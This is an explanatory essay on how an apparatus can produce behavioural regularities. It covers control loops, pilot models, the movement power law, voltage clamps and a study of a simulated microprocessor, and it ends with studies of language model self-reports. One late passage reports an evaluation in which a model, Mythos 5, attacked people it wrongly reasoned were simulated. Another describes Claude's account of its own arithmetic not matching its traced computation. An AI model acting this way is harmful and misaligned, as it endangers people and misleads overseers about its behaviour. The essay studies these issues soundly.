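Sometimes the feedback function doesn't fully determine the output either. If its slope is reversed at the centre, as in g(x) = −x + 2x³, three handle positions (−0.71, 0 and 0.71) leave an undisturbed cursor at zero. The middle one is unstable. Which of the other two a subject uses depends on where the handle was before and how the subject moved it, and the inverse of g doesn't contain that information.

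### Fast disturbances and time delays

Feedback takes time, and treating it as a chain of separate stimuli and responses gives the wrong answer. In the loop with U = −30 and V = 1, the organism responds to a disturbance of 1 with −30, which moves the input to −29. The next response is 870, and the responses keep growing in size. Powers showed that the problem disappears if the output moves only part of the way towards its new value at each step. If it moves 1/31 of the way, it reaches −0.968 in one step and stays there, as the equations predict. If it moves more than 2/31 of the way, the loop is unstable.

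In *Control with an Eye for Perception*, a tutorial on control theory for perception researchers, Flach explains the corresponding limit in physical systems. Every real loop has a delay, which takes up a larger fraction of a cycle when the disturbance is faster. If the delay reaches half a cycle, the correction adds to the error. The loop gain has to fall below 1 in magnitude before that point, so no organism can have a large loop gain for fast disturbances. Pilots who react too strongly for the delays in their aircraft can make the aircraft oscillate.

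Fast disturbances can reveal properties of the organism that slow ones do not, as a simple model shows. Suppose two people each correct an error at a rate of four times its size per second, but one reacts after 0.1 seconds and the other after 0.2. If the disturbance takes about 16 seconds to complete a cycle, both people reduce its effect to 10 per cent of its uncorrected size, and their records are almost identical. If a cycle takes 1.6 seconds, the quicker person reduces the effect only to 89 per cent, and the slower person increases it to 129 per cent.

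Powers deliberately kept to slow disturbances, with frequencies up to about 0.2 cycles per second, and left the fast range to engineers studying the limits of pilots and gunners. The behavioural illusion therefore depends partly on which disturbances experimenters choose. A sudden jump contains fast components, so the first moments after it can reveal reaction time and overshoot, even if the environment entirely determines the final response.

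### Pilots who adapt to the vehicle

Engineers studying pilots first hoped to measure a single human response that would apply to any aircraft. In *Human Pilot Dynamics in Compensatory Systems*, McRuer, Graham and colleagues (1965) reported experiments that varied both the vehicle and the signal the pilot had to follow, and stressed how adaptive pilots were. As Flach recounts, McRuer's group found that the pilot's measured response changed with the vehicle, while the combined response of pilot and vehicle stayed nearly the same.

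This is the basis of the *crossover model*, named after the frequency at which the gain round the loop falls to 1. Near that frequency, pilot and vehicle together act like the two people in the example above, correcting an error at a rate proportional to its size after a short delay. If the stick sets the vehicle's position, the pilot has to move the stick at a rate proportional to the error. If the stick sets the vehicle's speed, the pilot has to move it by an amount proportional to the error. If the stick sets acceleration, the pilot has to react to how fast the error is changing.

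Flach finds this unsurprising in hindsight, because the requirements for stable and accurate control apply to the whole loop. Anyone who does the task well must compensate for the vehicle's characteristics. A pilot's response measured in one aircraft is therefore a poor guide to how the same pilot will respond in another, and some of the regularity in the combined response comes from the task.

In the crossover result, unlike the behavioural illusion, the organism really changes. In the linear example, doubling the slope of g changed the response to a disturbance from −0.968 to −0.492 although U stayed at −30. If the pilot adapted by halving U to −15, which keeps the loop gain at −30, the response would be −0.484. The disturbance response therefore barely distinguishes a pilot who adapted from one who didn't, but the adapted pilot leaves about twice as much error uncorrected.

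Pilots also produce movements at frequencies that the test signal doesn't contain, which engineers call the *remnant*. A linear system responds only at the frequencies of its input, so a linear response curve leaves out this evidence about the pilot. The remnant's source is still ambiguous, since Flach describes models that attribute it to random noise in perception and movement, to sampling the display at intervals, and to abrupt all-or-nothing corrections. For vehicles or processes that respond very slowly, Flach considers the continuous models totally inadequate, because people then act in separate steps.

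### The power law of movement

People who draw an ellipse slow down at its tight ends. In 1983, Francesco Lacquaniti and colleagues described this with a power law, in which the hand's speed is proportional to the cube root of the path's radius of curvature. The radius of curvature at a point is the radius of the circle that best fits the path there. On an ellipse 20 centimetres long and 10 wide, it is 2.5 centimetres at the ends and 20 on the flatter sides. The radius is eight times as large on the sides, so the hand should move twice as fast there.

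Fraser, Di Luca and Cook (2025), in *Biological kinematics*, list similar findings for walking, eye movements, tongue movements and crawling in fly larvae. They also report that the mechanism is unknown. Some researchers attribute the law to the brain's planning of smooth movements, some to the mechanics of muscles and joints, and others consider it a statistical illusion.

That third view comes from Richard Marken and Dennis Shaffer, who argued in 2017 that the power law is an example of the behavioural illusion. Marken and Shaffer (2018), in *The power law as behavioral illusion*, defend the argument against two sets of critics. It starts from an equation that relates speed V and radius R:

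V³ = R × D

Here D is a quantity calculated from the velocities and accelerations in the two directions of the drawing. Taking logarithms gives log V = ⅓ log R + ⅓ log D. Researchers usually fit log V to log R alone. They find an exponent of one third if D is unrelated to R; otherwise the exponent shifts by an amount that can be predicted from how the two are related. Marken and Shaffer concluded that the law comes from the mathematics of speed and curvature and provides no information about how people produce movements.

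Myrka Zago and colleagues replied that D depends on speed and curvature, so the equation is an identity. Taylor (2018), in *Comments on Marken and Shaffer*, questioned the logic and added that research on the law would continue unchanged even if the analysis were correct. Marken and Shaffer answered that a regression doesn't require its predictors to be independent, and that other researchers had used the same equation. Both points are true, but they don't answer the objection.

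The equation holds for every curved movement, including those that break the power law. If someone traces the same ellipse at constant speed, R is still eight times larger on the flat sides, but D is eight times smaller there, so the equation still holds. The exponent relating speed to radius is then zero, although the equation still contains its one third. Because the equation is true in both cases, it can't explain why people's drawings follow the power law.

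The equation also does not show that one third is the true exponent. The acceleration towards the centre of a curve is *a* = V²/R, so log V = ½ log R + ½ log *a* is equally true. By the same reasoning, the true exponent would be one half, and researchers who found one third would have left out *a*.

Experiments are needed to find out why D stays nearly constant when people draw. If the hand's movement combines two smooth oscillations at right angles with the same frequency, D is exactly constant on an ellipse and the one-third law follows. Explaining why the hand would move this way requires studying movement planning, muscles and limbs.

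Marken and Shaffer checked the orbits of planets and agreed that they don't follow the law, but found that thrown frisbees and toy helicopters do. They attribute differences in the exponent to the trajectory, regardless of what produced it. But a trajectory in this sense includes its timing, which is what researchers want to explain. The same ellipse can be traced at constant speed or more slowly at its ends, so its shape doesn't determine the timing.

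Their reply also includes a new experiment that is closer to Powers's work. A person moved a mouse to make a cursor trace ellipses while the computer added a disturbance. In a typical 30-second trial, the exponent was 0.30 for the cursor and 0.05 for the mouse, and the correlation between mouse and cursor movements was only 0.53. A simple control model reproduced the mouse movements with a correlation of 0.998.

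The experiment supports part of their case. The law described the path the person was controlling, but the hand movements that produced it followed no such law, so a researcher could not have inferred them from the cursor's exponent. However, the apparatus didn't force the cursor to slow down at the ends of the ellipse. The disturbance was random, and the person could have chosen another speed. In Powers's terms, the regularity was in the reference pattern, which comes from the organism and doesn't drop out of the equations.

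In the cubic experiment, Powers could name the feedback function, calculate its inverse and show that the response followed it. But Marken and Shaffer do not identify a feedback function whose inverse gives the one-third exponent. Showing that behaviour is under control, and that a regularity does not describe muscle forces, does not establish that the environment produced the regularity.

Marken and Shaffer come close to a more promising explanation at the end of the reply. In an experiment by Paolo Viviani and Natale Stucchi, people adjusted a moving spot of light until its speed looked uniform, and settled on motion close to the one-third law. Marken and Shaffer suggest that people may control a perceived speed related to D and keep it constant. If so, the law would be evidence about which quantity the organism controls.

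In *Behavioral illusions*, Marken, Kennaway and Gulrez (2022) described three kinds of illusion, which they attributed to studying a closed-loop system with methods meant for open-loop ones. The paper's keywords include the two-thirds power law.

There is better reason to suspect that the apparatus contributes to the power law. Fraser and colleagues describe simulations in which an ellipse traced at constant speed, with 2 millimetres of random noise added, gave an exponent near one third under the usual analysis. A common smoothing filter produced the same false result from constant-speed data. Unlike the identity, these errors can make the law appear in measurements of movements that don't follow it, so some published exponents may reflect the tablet and the software.

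Other evidence is hard to explain as an artefact alone. Dongsung Huh and Terrence Sejnowski calculated the smoothest way to draw various shapes, predicted a different exponent for each, and confirmed the pattern in people's drawings. In *Spatiomotor dynamics of hand movements during the drawing of memory guided trajectories*, Tyler et al. (2025) found that people drawing complex figures from memory, without seeing their hand, departed from the simple law: their speed rose more steeply with the radius on tight curves and levelled off on shallow ones.

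Fraser and colleagues also cite changes in the exponent in people who had taken haloperidol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors. The drug affects the person and not the geometry of the drawing task, but it could still change the exponent indirectly, for instance by making the hand less steady and so adding noise. To separate these possibilities, Fraser and colleagues require an analysis to find the law in artificial movements constructed to follow it and to reject the law in those constructed to break it.

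## Experiments that separate the system from the apparatus

An experimenter can test whether a regularity belongs to the system or to the apparatus by changing only the apparatus and checking whether the regularity stays the same. Powers did this by making the handle's effect on the cursor cubic. The response curve changed to match, so it described the computer program, which was part of the apparatus.

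Hodgkin, Huxley and Katz (1952), in *Measurement of current-voltage relations in the membrane of the giant axon*, used three methods to measure the membrane capacity of the squid's giant axon, a large nerve fibre. Capacity is the charge needed to change the voltage across the membrane by a given amount. Forcing the voltage to jump and adding up the surge of current gave an average of 0.89 microfarads per square centimetre. Brief shocks gave 0.91, and a constant current gave 1.13. The last figure adds little because it comes from only two axons, with values of 0.78 and 1.49. The close agreement between the first two figures is evidence that the capacity is a property of the membrane and not of either method.

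This kind of agreement isn't proof, because two set-ups can share the feature that produced the result. A thermostat moved between two houses that lose heat at the same rate will give the same heating log in both. Laboratories with different drawing tablets could all find the power law of movement because they smooth their data with the same filter. Agreement is stronger evidence when the set-ups differ in the features that could have produced the result, but the experimenter has to think of those features.

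A property that changes with the apparatus may still belong to the system. Weakly electric fish sense nearby objects through distortions in an electric field that they generate. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues) recounts that researchers used to distort the field across the whole fish, which the fish treated as a communication signal. When researchers distorted only a small area, as prey does, they found a filtering system in the hindbrain that processes these local distortions differently. The results depended on the stimulus because the fish responds differently to the two kinds of distortion.

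A useful test is whether the change can be predicted without knowing how the system works. Someone who knows a house's insulation can calculate the slope of its heating log without knowing how the thermostat works. But nobody could predict from the electrodes alone that a fish would respond differently to wide and narrow distortions.

If a system's behaviour does depend on context, its description can also include that dependence. The currents in Hodgkin and colleagues' axons developed about six times as fast at 22°C as at 6°C, or roughly three times as fast for every ten-degree rise. This temperature dependence is a property of the membrane, and measurements at other temperatures can test whether the same rate holds.

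### The test for the controlled variable

Powers used the *test for the controlled variable* to find out which quantity a person is controlling. The test works because outside influences change a quantity less when the person is controlling it.

In experiment 5, the screen showed four cursors side by side, each moving up and down with its own random disturbance. A single handle moved all four by equal amounts, but it moved cursors 1 and 3 in the opposite direction to cursors 2 and 4. Powers asked the subject to pick one cursor and hold it steady. An observer can find out which one as follows:

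1. Guess a quantity, such as the height of cursor 1.
2. Record the handle and the disturbances, and work out from the apparatus how each affects that quantity.
3. Calculate how much the quantity would vary if the handle's movements were unrelated to the disturbances. The variances of unrelated influences add up, so this *expected variance* is the sum of their contributions.
4. Compare it with the observed variance. If the observed variance is much smaller, the handle has been cancelling the disturbance.
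5. Block the subject's view of the quantity and check that control stops.

Suppose each disturbance has a variance of 1 and the subject controls cursor 1 perfectly. The handle then mirrors the first disturbance, so its variance is also 1, and the expected variance of every cursor is 2. Cursors 2, 3 and 4 do have a variance of 2, but cursor 1 has a variance of zero.

Picking the cursor that moves most closely with the hand would give the wrong answer. In this example, the handle has a correlation of 0.71, ignoring sign, with each cursor the subject disregards, and no correlation with the controlled cursor. Powers's real subjects produced correlations of up to 0.8 with quantities they weren't controlling.

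Powers expressed the comparison of variances as a stability score, which is zero when they match and negative when the observed variance is smaller. In the earlier experiments with one cursor, the score was typically between −4 and −9. Uncontrolled cursors scored between −1 and 1 in short runs and close to zero in ten-minute runs.

The last step guards against quantities that stay steady for some other reason. A bowl of water next to a thermostat's sensor also stays near 20 degrees, but covering the sensor affects the heating and covering the bowl does not. When Powers hid the controlled cursor behind a strip of cardboard, the subject lost control of it, but hiding the other cursors had no effect.

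In experiment 6, Powers asked subjects to hold some other aspect of the same display constant, without naming one. Most were baffled at first, and some needed broad hints. One solution is to keep cursor 1 level with cursor 4. The handle moves these two in opposite directions, so a subject can close any gap between them while both drift up and down together. Other solutions keep three cursors in a straight line or at a fixed angle. Powers counted 16 quantities that a subject could control, including the four single cursors. A subject could control only one at a time because the handle moves in one dimension.

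The table shows what the test would find for a subject with perfect control, again with disturbances of variance 1:

| Quantity tested | Expected variance, holding cursor 1 | Observed | Expected variance, keeping 1 level with 4 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of cursor 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Height of cursor 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Height of cursor 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Height of cursor 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
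| Gap between 1 and 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The person, not the apparatus, determines which of the 16 quantities stays steady, since the handle always affects all of them. The test can reveal this choice without access to the person's brain.

But the observer has to guess the right quantity, and a wrong guess can partly succeed. When the subject keeps cursors 1 and 4 level, each has only a third of its expected variance, although the subject isn't controlling the height of either. An observer who tested only single cursors might conclude that the subject was controlling two of them badly. Trying more candidates helps, but the list may not include the right one.

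Sometimes the available disturbances can't separate two candidates. In *Doing Research on Purpose*, Marken (2014) recommends computer simulations for such cases. For each candidate, the experimenter builds a model that controls it and compares the model's behaviour with the person's. Marken also applies the test to people catching fly balls, where the controlled variable has to be something the catcher can see.

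Correctly identifying the controlled quantity still leaves the mechanism unknown. When Powers reversed the handle's effect near the centre, a model with three levels matched the subjects as well as the simple simulation did, except in its first move. Both models controlled the right quantity, so this test could not distinguish them.

### Opening the loop

An experimenter can learn more about a controller by taking over its input. For example, they could put the sensor of a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a water bath held at 19.9 degrees. One make might respond with a steady 2,000 watts, while another might keep raising the power for as long as the error lasts. In a house, both would keep the room within a fraction of a degree of 20 and produce almost the same heating log.

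The *voltage clamp* does this to a nerve membrane. The inside of a resting axon has a negative voltage relative to the outside. A rise in this voltage makes the membrane more permeable to positively charged sodium ions, which flow in and raise the voltage further. The Physiological Society's *A companion guide to the Hodgkin-Huxley papers* (2022) calls this a rare example of positive feedback in physiology. Once a shock raises the voltage by 12 to 15 millivolts, the axon fires an *action potential*, a pulse of about 100 millivolts whose basic shape doesn't depend on the strength of the shock. Stronger shocks therefore reveal little about how the permeability depends on voltage.

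Hodgkin and colleagues pushed two fine silver wires down the middle of an axon. One wire measured the voltage. Through the other, an amplifier sent whatever current was needed to move the voltage to a chosen level and hold it there. The voltage reached that level within about a millionth of a second, with an accuracy of 1 or 2 per cent. The wires also kept the voltage the same along the stretch under study, so no current flowed lengthwise.

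The current through the membrane has two parts:

I = C dV/dt + Iᵢ

The term with the capacity C is the current that charges the membrane, and Iᵢ is the current that ions carry across it. While the voltage V is constant, dV/dt is zero, so only the ionic current is left. The amplifier has to match that current to keep the voltage constant, so its output gives the ionic current at a known voltage.

The amplifier is a control system, and the membrane is part of its surroundings. As with the thermostat, its output reflects the surroundings and reveals little about the controller. The same relationship produces the behavioural illusion, but here the experimenters want to study the surroundings. A different amplifier that held the voltage equally well would give the same record.

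When Hodgkin and colleagues raised the voltage by 65 millivolts, an inward current rose to 600 microamps per square centimetre and was followed by an outward current of up to 1,300. Lowering the voltage by the same amount produced a steady current of only about 30. Without the voltage clamp's amplifier, the inward current would have raised the voltage by 750 volts per second, or 75 millivolts in a tenth of a millisecond. The clamp prevented this, so they could measure the current for as long as they liked.

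To find out which ions carried the early current, Hodgkin and Huxley replaced the sodium in the surrounding seawater with choline, which can't pass through the sodium pathways. The inward current disappeared. But the replacement also raised the seawater's resistance and distorted the record, so they repeated the experiment with 30 and 10 per cent of the normal sodium. If sodium carries the early current, the voltage at which that current reverses should fall by 58 × log₁₀(1/0.3), or 30 millivolts, in the first solution and by 58 millivolts in the second. According to the Physiological Society, the observed shifts matched the predictions closely. This match is stronger evidence than an unchanged record would be, because the hypothesis predicted the size of each shift.

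Comparing different clamps also separated a real feature of the membrane from an artefact of the electrode. Kenneth Cole's earlier clamp used a single wire both to measure voltage and to pass current. Its records showed the inward current rising smoothly after a delay, which seemed to conflict with Huxley's simulations, according to *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels*. Hodgkin and Huxley suspected slow electronics, but they later found the same smooth rise with their own two-wire clamp, and Hodgkin accepted that it was real. However, the single wire had distorted Cole's larger outward currents.

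### When opening the loop changes the system

Inserting the wires could have damaged the axon. Before each experiment, Hodgkin and colleagues disconnected the amplifier, gave the axon a short shock, and abandoned the experiment if the action potential was smaller than about 85 millivolts.

They also had measurements with the loop closed. After a shock, they could calculate the ionic current from how fast the voltage was changing. It was zero at rest and at 12 and 110 millivolts above rest. Under the clamp, the early current in a different axon was zero at rest and at 12 and 106 millivolts. The sizes of the currents are harder to compare because they also depend on time.

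A stricter check is to close the loop again in a model. Hodgkin and Huxley used their clamp data to write equations for the membrane, then let the voltage in those equations change freely. *The 70-year search for the voltage-sensing mechanism of ion channels* reports that the model accurately described the action potential's time course, threshold and propagation. If the clamp had seriously altered how the membrane responds to voltage, the model would probably have got these wrong.

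The Physiological Society stresses how artificial the clamp is, since the voltage in a working nerve varies over time and along the axon. An experimenter can make the imposed voltage more natural by having the amplifier replay an action potential. *Exploring the Coordination of Cardiac Ion Channels With Action Potential Clamp Technique* contrasts this method with the usual voltage steps and ramps.

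Opening the loop is riskier with animals and people, who may notice that their actions have stopped working. Some of Powers's subjects complained that the handle was broken when its effect was merely reversed near the centre. If the handle had done nothing, they might have given up, and the experimenter would have recorded the behaviour of people who were no longer trying.

To study how zebrafish larvae hunt, researchers sometimes fix a larva in agar and show it artificial prey on a small screen. The larva can't swim towards the prey, so much of the normal loop is missing. Krakauer and colleagues describe a way to check whether the larva still treats the image as prey. Free-swimming larvae turn both eyes inwards when they detect prey and at no other time, so researchers can count how often fixed larvae do the same. The eye movement shows that the hunt has started, but not that the rest of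 it would go normally. Researchers could devise this check only because they had already studied free-swimming larvae.

### Is access to the inside enough?

Hodgkin and colleagues put wires inside the axon, so they were no longer treating it as a black box. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much a researcher can learn from complete access to a system's internals. They applied standard methods from neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip and reconstructed the connections between its 3,510 transistors, accurately enough for the simulation to run video games.

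Engineers already know how this processor works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out using registers, which hold small numbers, and arithmetic circuits. Jonas and Kording could therefore check each method's findings against the right answer. The "behaviours" they studied were the first ten seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, with nobody playing.

Jonas and Kording began by disabling the transistors one at a time, forcing each to stay on, and checking whether the processor still drew the game's first frame. All three games needed 1,560 of the transistors. Another 200 were each needed by only two games, and 186 by only one. The transistors perform simple operations such as addition, and Jonas and Kording doubted that the findings would generalise to other games. Calling some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors" would reflect the choice of three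 games, so the label would probably fail the test of changing the apparatus.

Damage to larger parts can be more informative. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, an earlier thought experiment, imagines a neuropsychologist who examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. The computers that can't display video all have damaged video cards. The neuropsychologist correctly concludes that video needs the card. This would help someone repair a computer, but it doesn't explain how the card produces a picture.

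Jonas and Kording also compared how often each transistor switched on with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness, much as some neurons respond to particular features of an image, but none of the five they displayed had a direct role in setting the pixel's brightness. The relationship probably arose because both brightness and transistor activity changed between stages of the game.

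Another method, *Granger causality*, tests whether the past activity of one region improves predictions of another region's activity. It correctly detected that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it reported communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. Researchers could tell which of these results were correct only because they had the circuit diagram.

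Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns and compared these with 25 known signals. Some patterns matched the processor's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both are real parts of the mechanism, but knowing about them doesn't explain how the processor carries out an instruction.

The study tested methods only on the start of three games, and a method that failed there might do better with other data. Jonas and Kording suggested making the processor repeat a single operation, so that the effect of disabling a transistor would be easier to interpret. They also thought that better theory would help, since someone who knew that processors contain adders could look for one. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) recommends that tinnitus research adopt their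 basic approach of testing methods on systems that researchers fully understand.

Michael Lewicki, a specialist in neural processing, told Communications of the ACM that one group's failure wasn't comparable with decades of work by a whole field, though he agreed that data are necessary but not sufficient. His objection is a fair reason to temper the study's pessimism about neuroscience, but it doesn't vindicate the particular analyses that gave misleading results.

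Krakauer and colleagues objected that ten seconds of activity without a player hardly counts as behaviour. They doubted that even a complete recording of a real game would have helped, because Jonas and Kording weren't testing any hypothesis about what the processor had to do. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study how the game's figures move, how the score changes and what the joystick does, and then look for the circuits that carry out those functions.

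Researchers also disagree about what would count as success. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) requires a description to be economical as well as faithful, which rules out storing a simulation of the whole system. Jonas and Kording started with such a simulation, which reproduced every transistor, so by that standard they still lacked a short enough description.

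*Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* took up their challenge with a circuit of fewer than a hundred neurons that tracks which way a fruit fly's head is pointing. The study derived the circuit's effective wiring, then searched for connection strengths that would make it work as a *ring attractor*, a loop of neurons in which a patch of activity marks the current direction. The result shows that this wiring can track direction as a ring attractor. Because the search selected strengths that produce this behaviour, showing that the fly's circuit works the same way would require measuring its real connections.

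Research on hearing shows how a hypothesis can guide the search for an internal mechanism. In 1948, Lloyd Jeffress proposed that an animal could locate a sound from the difference in its arrival time at the two ears. Signals from each ear would travel along paths of different lengths, and cells that fire only when two signals arrive together would indicate the sound's direction. As Krakauer and colleagues recount, researchers guided by this hypothesis later found much of the arrangement in barn owls. Gerbils also locate sounds, but researchers who examined their auditory system found that they use a different algorithm.

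## Asking a language model how it works

Unlike a squid's axon or a 6502 processor, a language model can fluently answer questions about how it works. It produces these answers token by token, as it does all its text. A *self-report*, meaning a system's own statement about its states or workings, is therefore one more output in the record, not a direct observation of its internal workings, and quite different causes can produce it.

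Suppose someone asks a model whether it is sure of an answer, and it replies that it is fairly confident. That reply could come from:

- descriptions in the training text, where countless people have called themselves fairly confident
- trained habits of self-description, if the developer rewarded modest-sounding replies
- the wording of the question, since "are you sure?" hints at doubt
- inference from the model's own earlier text, which may contain a "probably" that any reader could notice
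- the state asked about, such as internal activity that tracks how likely the answer is to be right

Only the last of these causes makes the reply depend on the state itself. Several causes can act together, and any of them may produce the same wording.

### Adding 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. Their method breaks the network's activity into *features*, patterns that respond to a recognisable property such as "ends in 9", and maps which features drive which others. Two groups of features worked in parallel. One combined "near 36" and "near 60" to estimate a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together these results give 95, the only number ending in 5 within five of 92.

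When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens, as taught in schools. The circuit they had traced works differently. Ordinary training does not compare a model's explanations with its computations, and the researchers suggested that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text but learned to add through a separate process.

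There is good evidence that the last-digit features affect the model's output. They also helped the model complete a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* by supplying the final digit of the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced them with features for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998.

The reply is false as an account of how the model calculated the answer, but "how did you get that?" can also be a request for a justification, and carrying the 1 is a good justification. Someone who knows 7 × 8 by heart might justify 56 by adding up sevens. Tracing is also incomplete, so it can't rule out some other contribution to the answer. Still, a person who had never seen the network would have given the same explanation, so the explanation is poor evidence about the network. Giving the model more sums wouldn't show which method it uses, because carrying and the traced method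 give the same totals.

### Changing the question

For self-reports, the apparatus includes the wording of the question, any examples in the prompt and the format of the answer. In *On Using Self-Report Studies to Analyze Language Models*, Pikuliak (2024) warned that models are even more prone than people to give whatever answer a prompt seems to call for. Pikuliak re-examined a study that had compared an early Claude model's answers to opinion polls with those of people in many countries. Claude's average similarity to the countries was 0.659, while a dummy model that gives every option the same probability scored 0.664. Claude didn't seem to be guessing, but its score is weak evidence that it has political opinions, because the dummy model could match it.

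*The Self-Report Inversion* (2026) varied the order and wording of questions to two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. It used 30 estimation problems, each with a misleading figure in the prompt. One prompt mentioned sources that put Senegal's population at 54 million, about three times the real number. The models had to list anything in the prompt that could bias their estimate, either before or after giving it. The study predicted that they would name the misleading figure more often when they made the list first. They named it 100 per cent of the time when listing first and 99.4 per cent when listing after, so the prediction failed.

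The figure had shifted the typical estimate by at least 15 per cent in only 8 of the 60 combinations of problem and model. The models often named it even where its effect was smaller, but one of the study's AI reviewers pointed out that these answers were correct, because the question was what *could* bias an estimate, and a misleading figure could. In a repeat of the experiment, the models were asked only for what had *actually changed* the estimate. The figure then counted as named in 8.9 per cent of trials before the estimate and 5.0 per cent after.

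Part of this drop came from stricter scoring. In the second run, a list counted only if it claimed a real influence. When the study rescored a sample of 60 lists under the first run's looser rule, between 42 and 79 per cent counted, depending on the group. The wording did change what the models wrote, but by less than the drop in the headline figures.

The answers to the second question also gave some information about individual estimates. The models named the misleading figure in 10 of the 24 trials where the estimate had moved at least 15 per cent towards it, and in 15 of the other 336. They could do this without access to an internal cause, since anyone who sees a model read 54 million and then answer 54 million can guess where the number came from. When the list came first, a model that had just said the figure had influenced it might also have given an estimate to match. When the study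 compared whole problems under the looser scoring rule, the models named the figure no more often on problems where it had mattered.

### Examples that pull the report

In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), Konrad kept the question fixed and changed the examples around it. Konrad first recorded how three small open models answered a set of questions under *steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to a network's internal activity. Each pattern was associated with joy, anger, fear or calm. Konrad then asked the same models, without steering, to predict how they would answer under a named emotion, such as joy. Some prompts included examples of answers given under a different emotion, such as anger.

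Konrad scored each prediction by its word overlap with the wrong emotion's answer minus its overlap with the right one. A positive score means that the prediction was closer to the wrong answer. Each figure is an average over 240 predictions:

| Examples in the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| Wrong emotion | 0.030 | 0.044 | 0.114 |
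| *In a second answer format:* | | | |
| Wrong emotion, unlabelled | 0.012 | 0.053 | 0.067 |
| Wrong emotion, correctly labelled | −0.002 | −0.016 | 0.010 |
| Wrong emotion, labelled as the right one | −0.010 | 0.094 | 0.041 |

The wrong examples pulled all three models' predictions towards the wrong emotion, even though the question still named the right one. Correct labels brought the scores back to about zero. False labels produced a clear pull in Gemma and Llama but not in Qwen.

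These shifts are small. The steered answers scored between −0.75 and −0.96, so Llama's shift of 0.126 covers about 14 per cent of the possible range. The first row of the table shows that even without misleading examples, the predictions were hardly closer to the right answer than to the wrong one, so there was little accurate self-prediction for the examples to disrupt. Konrad counts a score near zero as a pass, but a prediction unrelated to either emotion would also score zero. The test also concerns a hypothetical state, not one that the model was in when it answered.

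Konrad adds a formal argument that doesn't depend on these numbers. If a mechanism produces reports by reading an internal state, and the cause of that state is held fixed, another mechanism can produce the same reports with the same probabilities from the prompt alone. As with the serial and parallel searches, no number of such reports will distinguish the two mechanisms. Changing the internal state while keeping the prompt the same could distinguish them.

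### Trained self-description

A *base model* has only learned to continue text, and developers train it further to make an assistant. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) gave a 48-item questionnaire to 206 open models, including 67 pairs of a base model and the assistant made from it. The questionnaire has two scales, each scored from 0 to 1. One covers warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning, with statements such as "even little things can make me happy". The other covers distress, loss of control and risky ambitions, such as gaining power.

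Further training raised the warmth score in 62 of the 67 pairs, by 0.20 on average. The average distress score rose by 0.04, but individual changes ranged from −0.39 to 0.41. In one Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, the distress score fell from 0.47 to 0.08. Where a developer had released models from several stages of training, the large changes in distress came when the model learned from example replies, before any training on preferences or rewards.

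Plisiecki and colleagues also asked models to answer as a typical person. In an earlier round with 41 models, the quarter scoring lowest on distress items averaged 0.19 when answering as themselves and 0.47 when answering as a person. The highest-scoring quarter averaged 0.54 and 0.58. The low scorers could evidently produce the statements but didn't apply them to themselves. Plisiecki and colleagues attribute this to training that suppresses certain first-person claims, and the models' warmth to training that installs a persona. They conclude that self-reports mainly reveal response policies.

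That conclusion about what changes the answers is well supported, but it is less clear what the changes imply about accuracy. A typical person gets distressed and a language model may not, so a model that answers differently for the two could be right. Training could also have altered internal states along with the reports about them, and a questionnaire can't distinguish between these possibilities. The comparison between base models and assistants also includes the effect of a difference in format. Base models can't follow a chat format, so the researchers restricted them to the numbers on the scale, while the assistants answered in a chat.

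A model may also answer differently because it thinks it is being tested, so its answers in tests may not represent its answers elsewhere. It can also be wrong about its situation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an incident in which the model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a security evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. When they replicated the evaluation in simulation, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and justified this with invalid arguments. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

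### The outside observer

Psychologists met the same difficulty with people. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people who explain their own behaviour often don't observe its causes and rely instead on theories about what would plausibly cause it. In one study, shoppers comparing clothes laid out in a row chose the rightmost item four times as often as the leftmost. They said they had chosen by fabric and denied that position had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own opinions and changed their views as a result. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion.

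Such errors don't show where people's correct explanations come from, so Nisbett and Wilson compared people with outside observers. In a study of how memorised words affected later answers, they asked outsiders to guess which words would influence which answers. According to *The limits of introspection*, a later summary, the outsiders' guesses bore no relation to the real influences but closely matched the subjects' own guesses. Both groups presumably relied on the same theories about how words influence answers.

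Since both groups did badly, the comparison doesn't show that an outsider could match a person whose reports were accurate. Critics also objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. A reanalysis of one related study found evidence that its subjects did have access to their mental processes.

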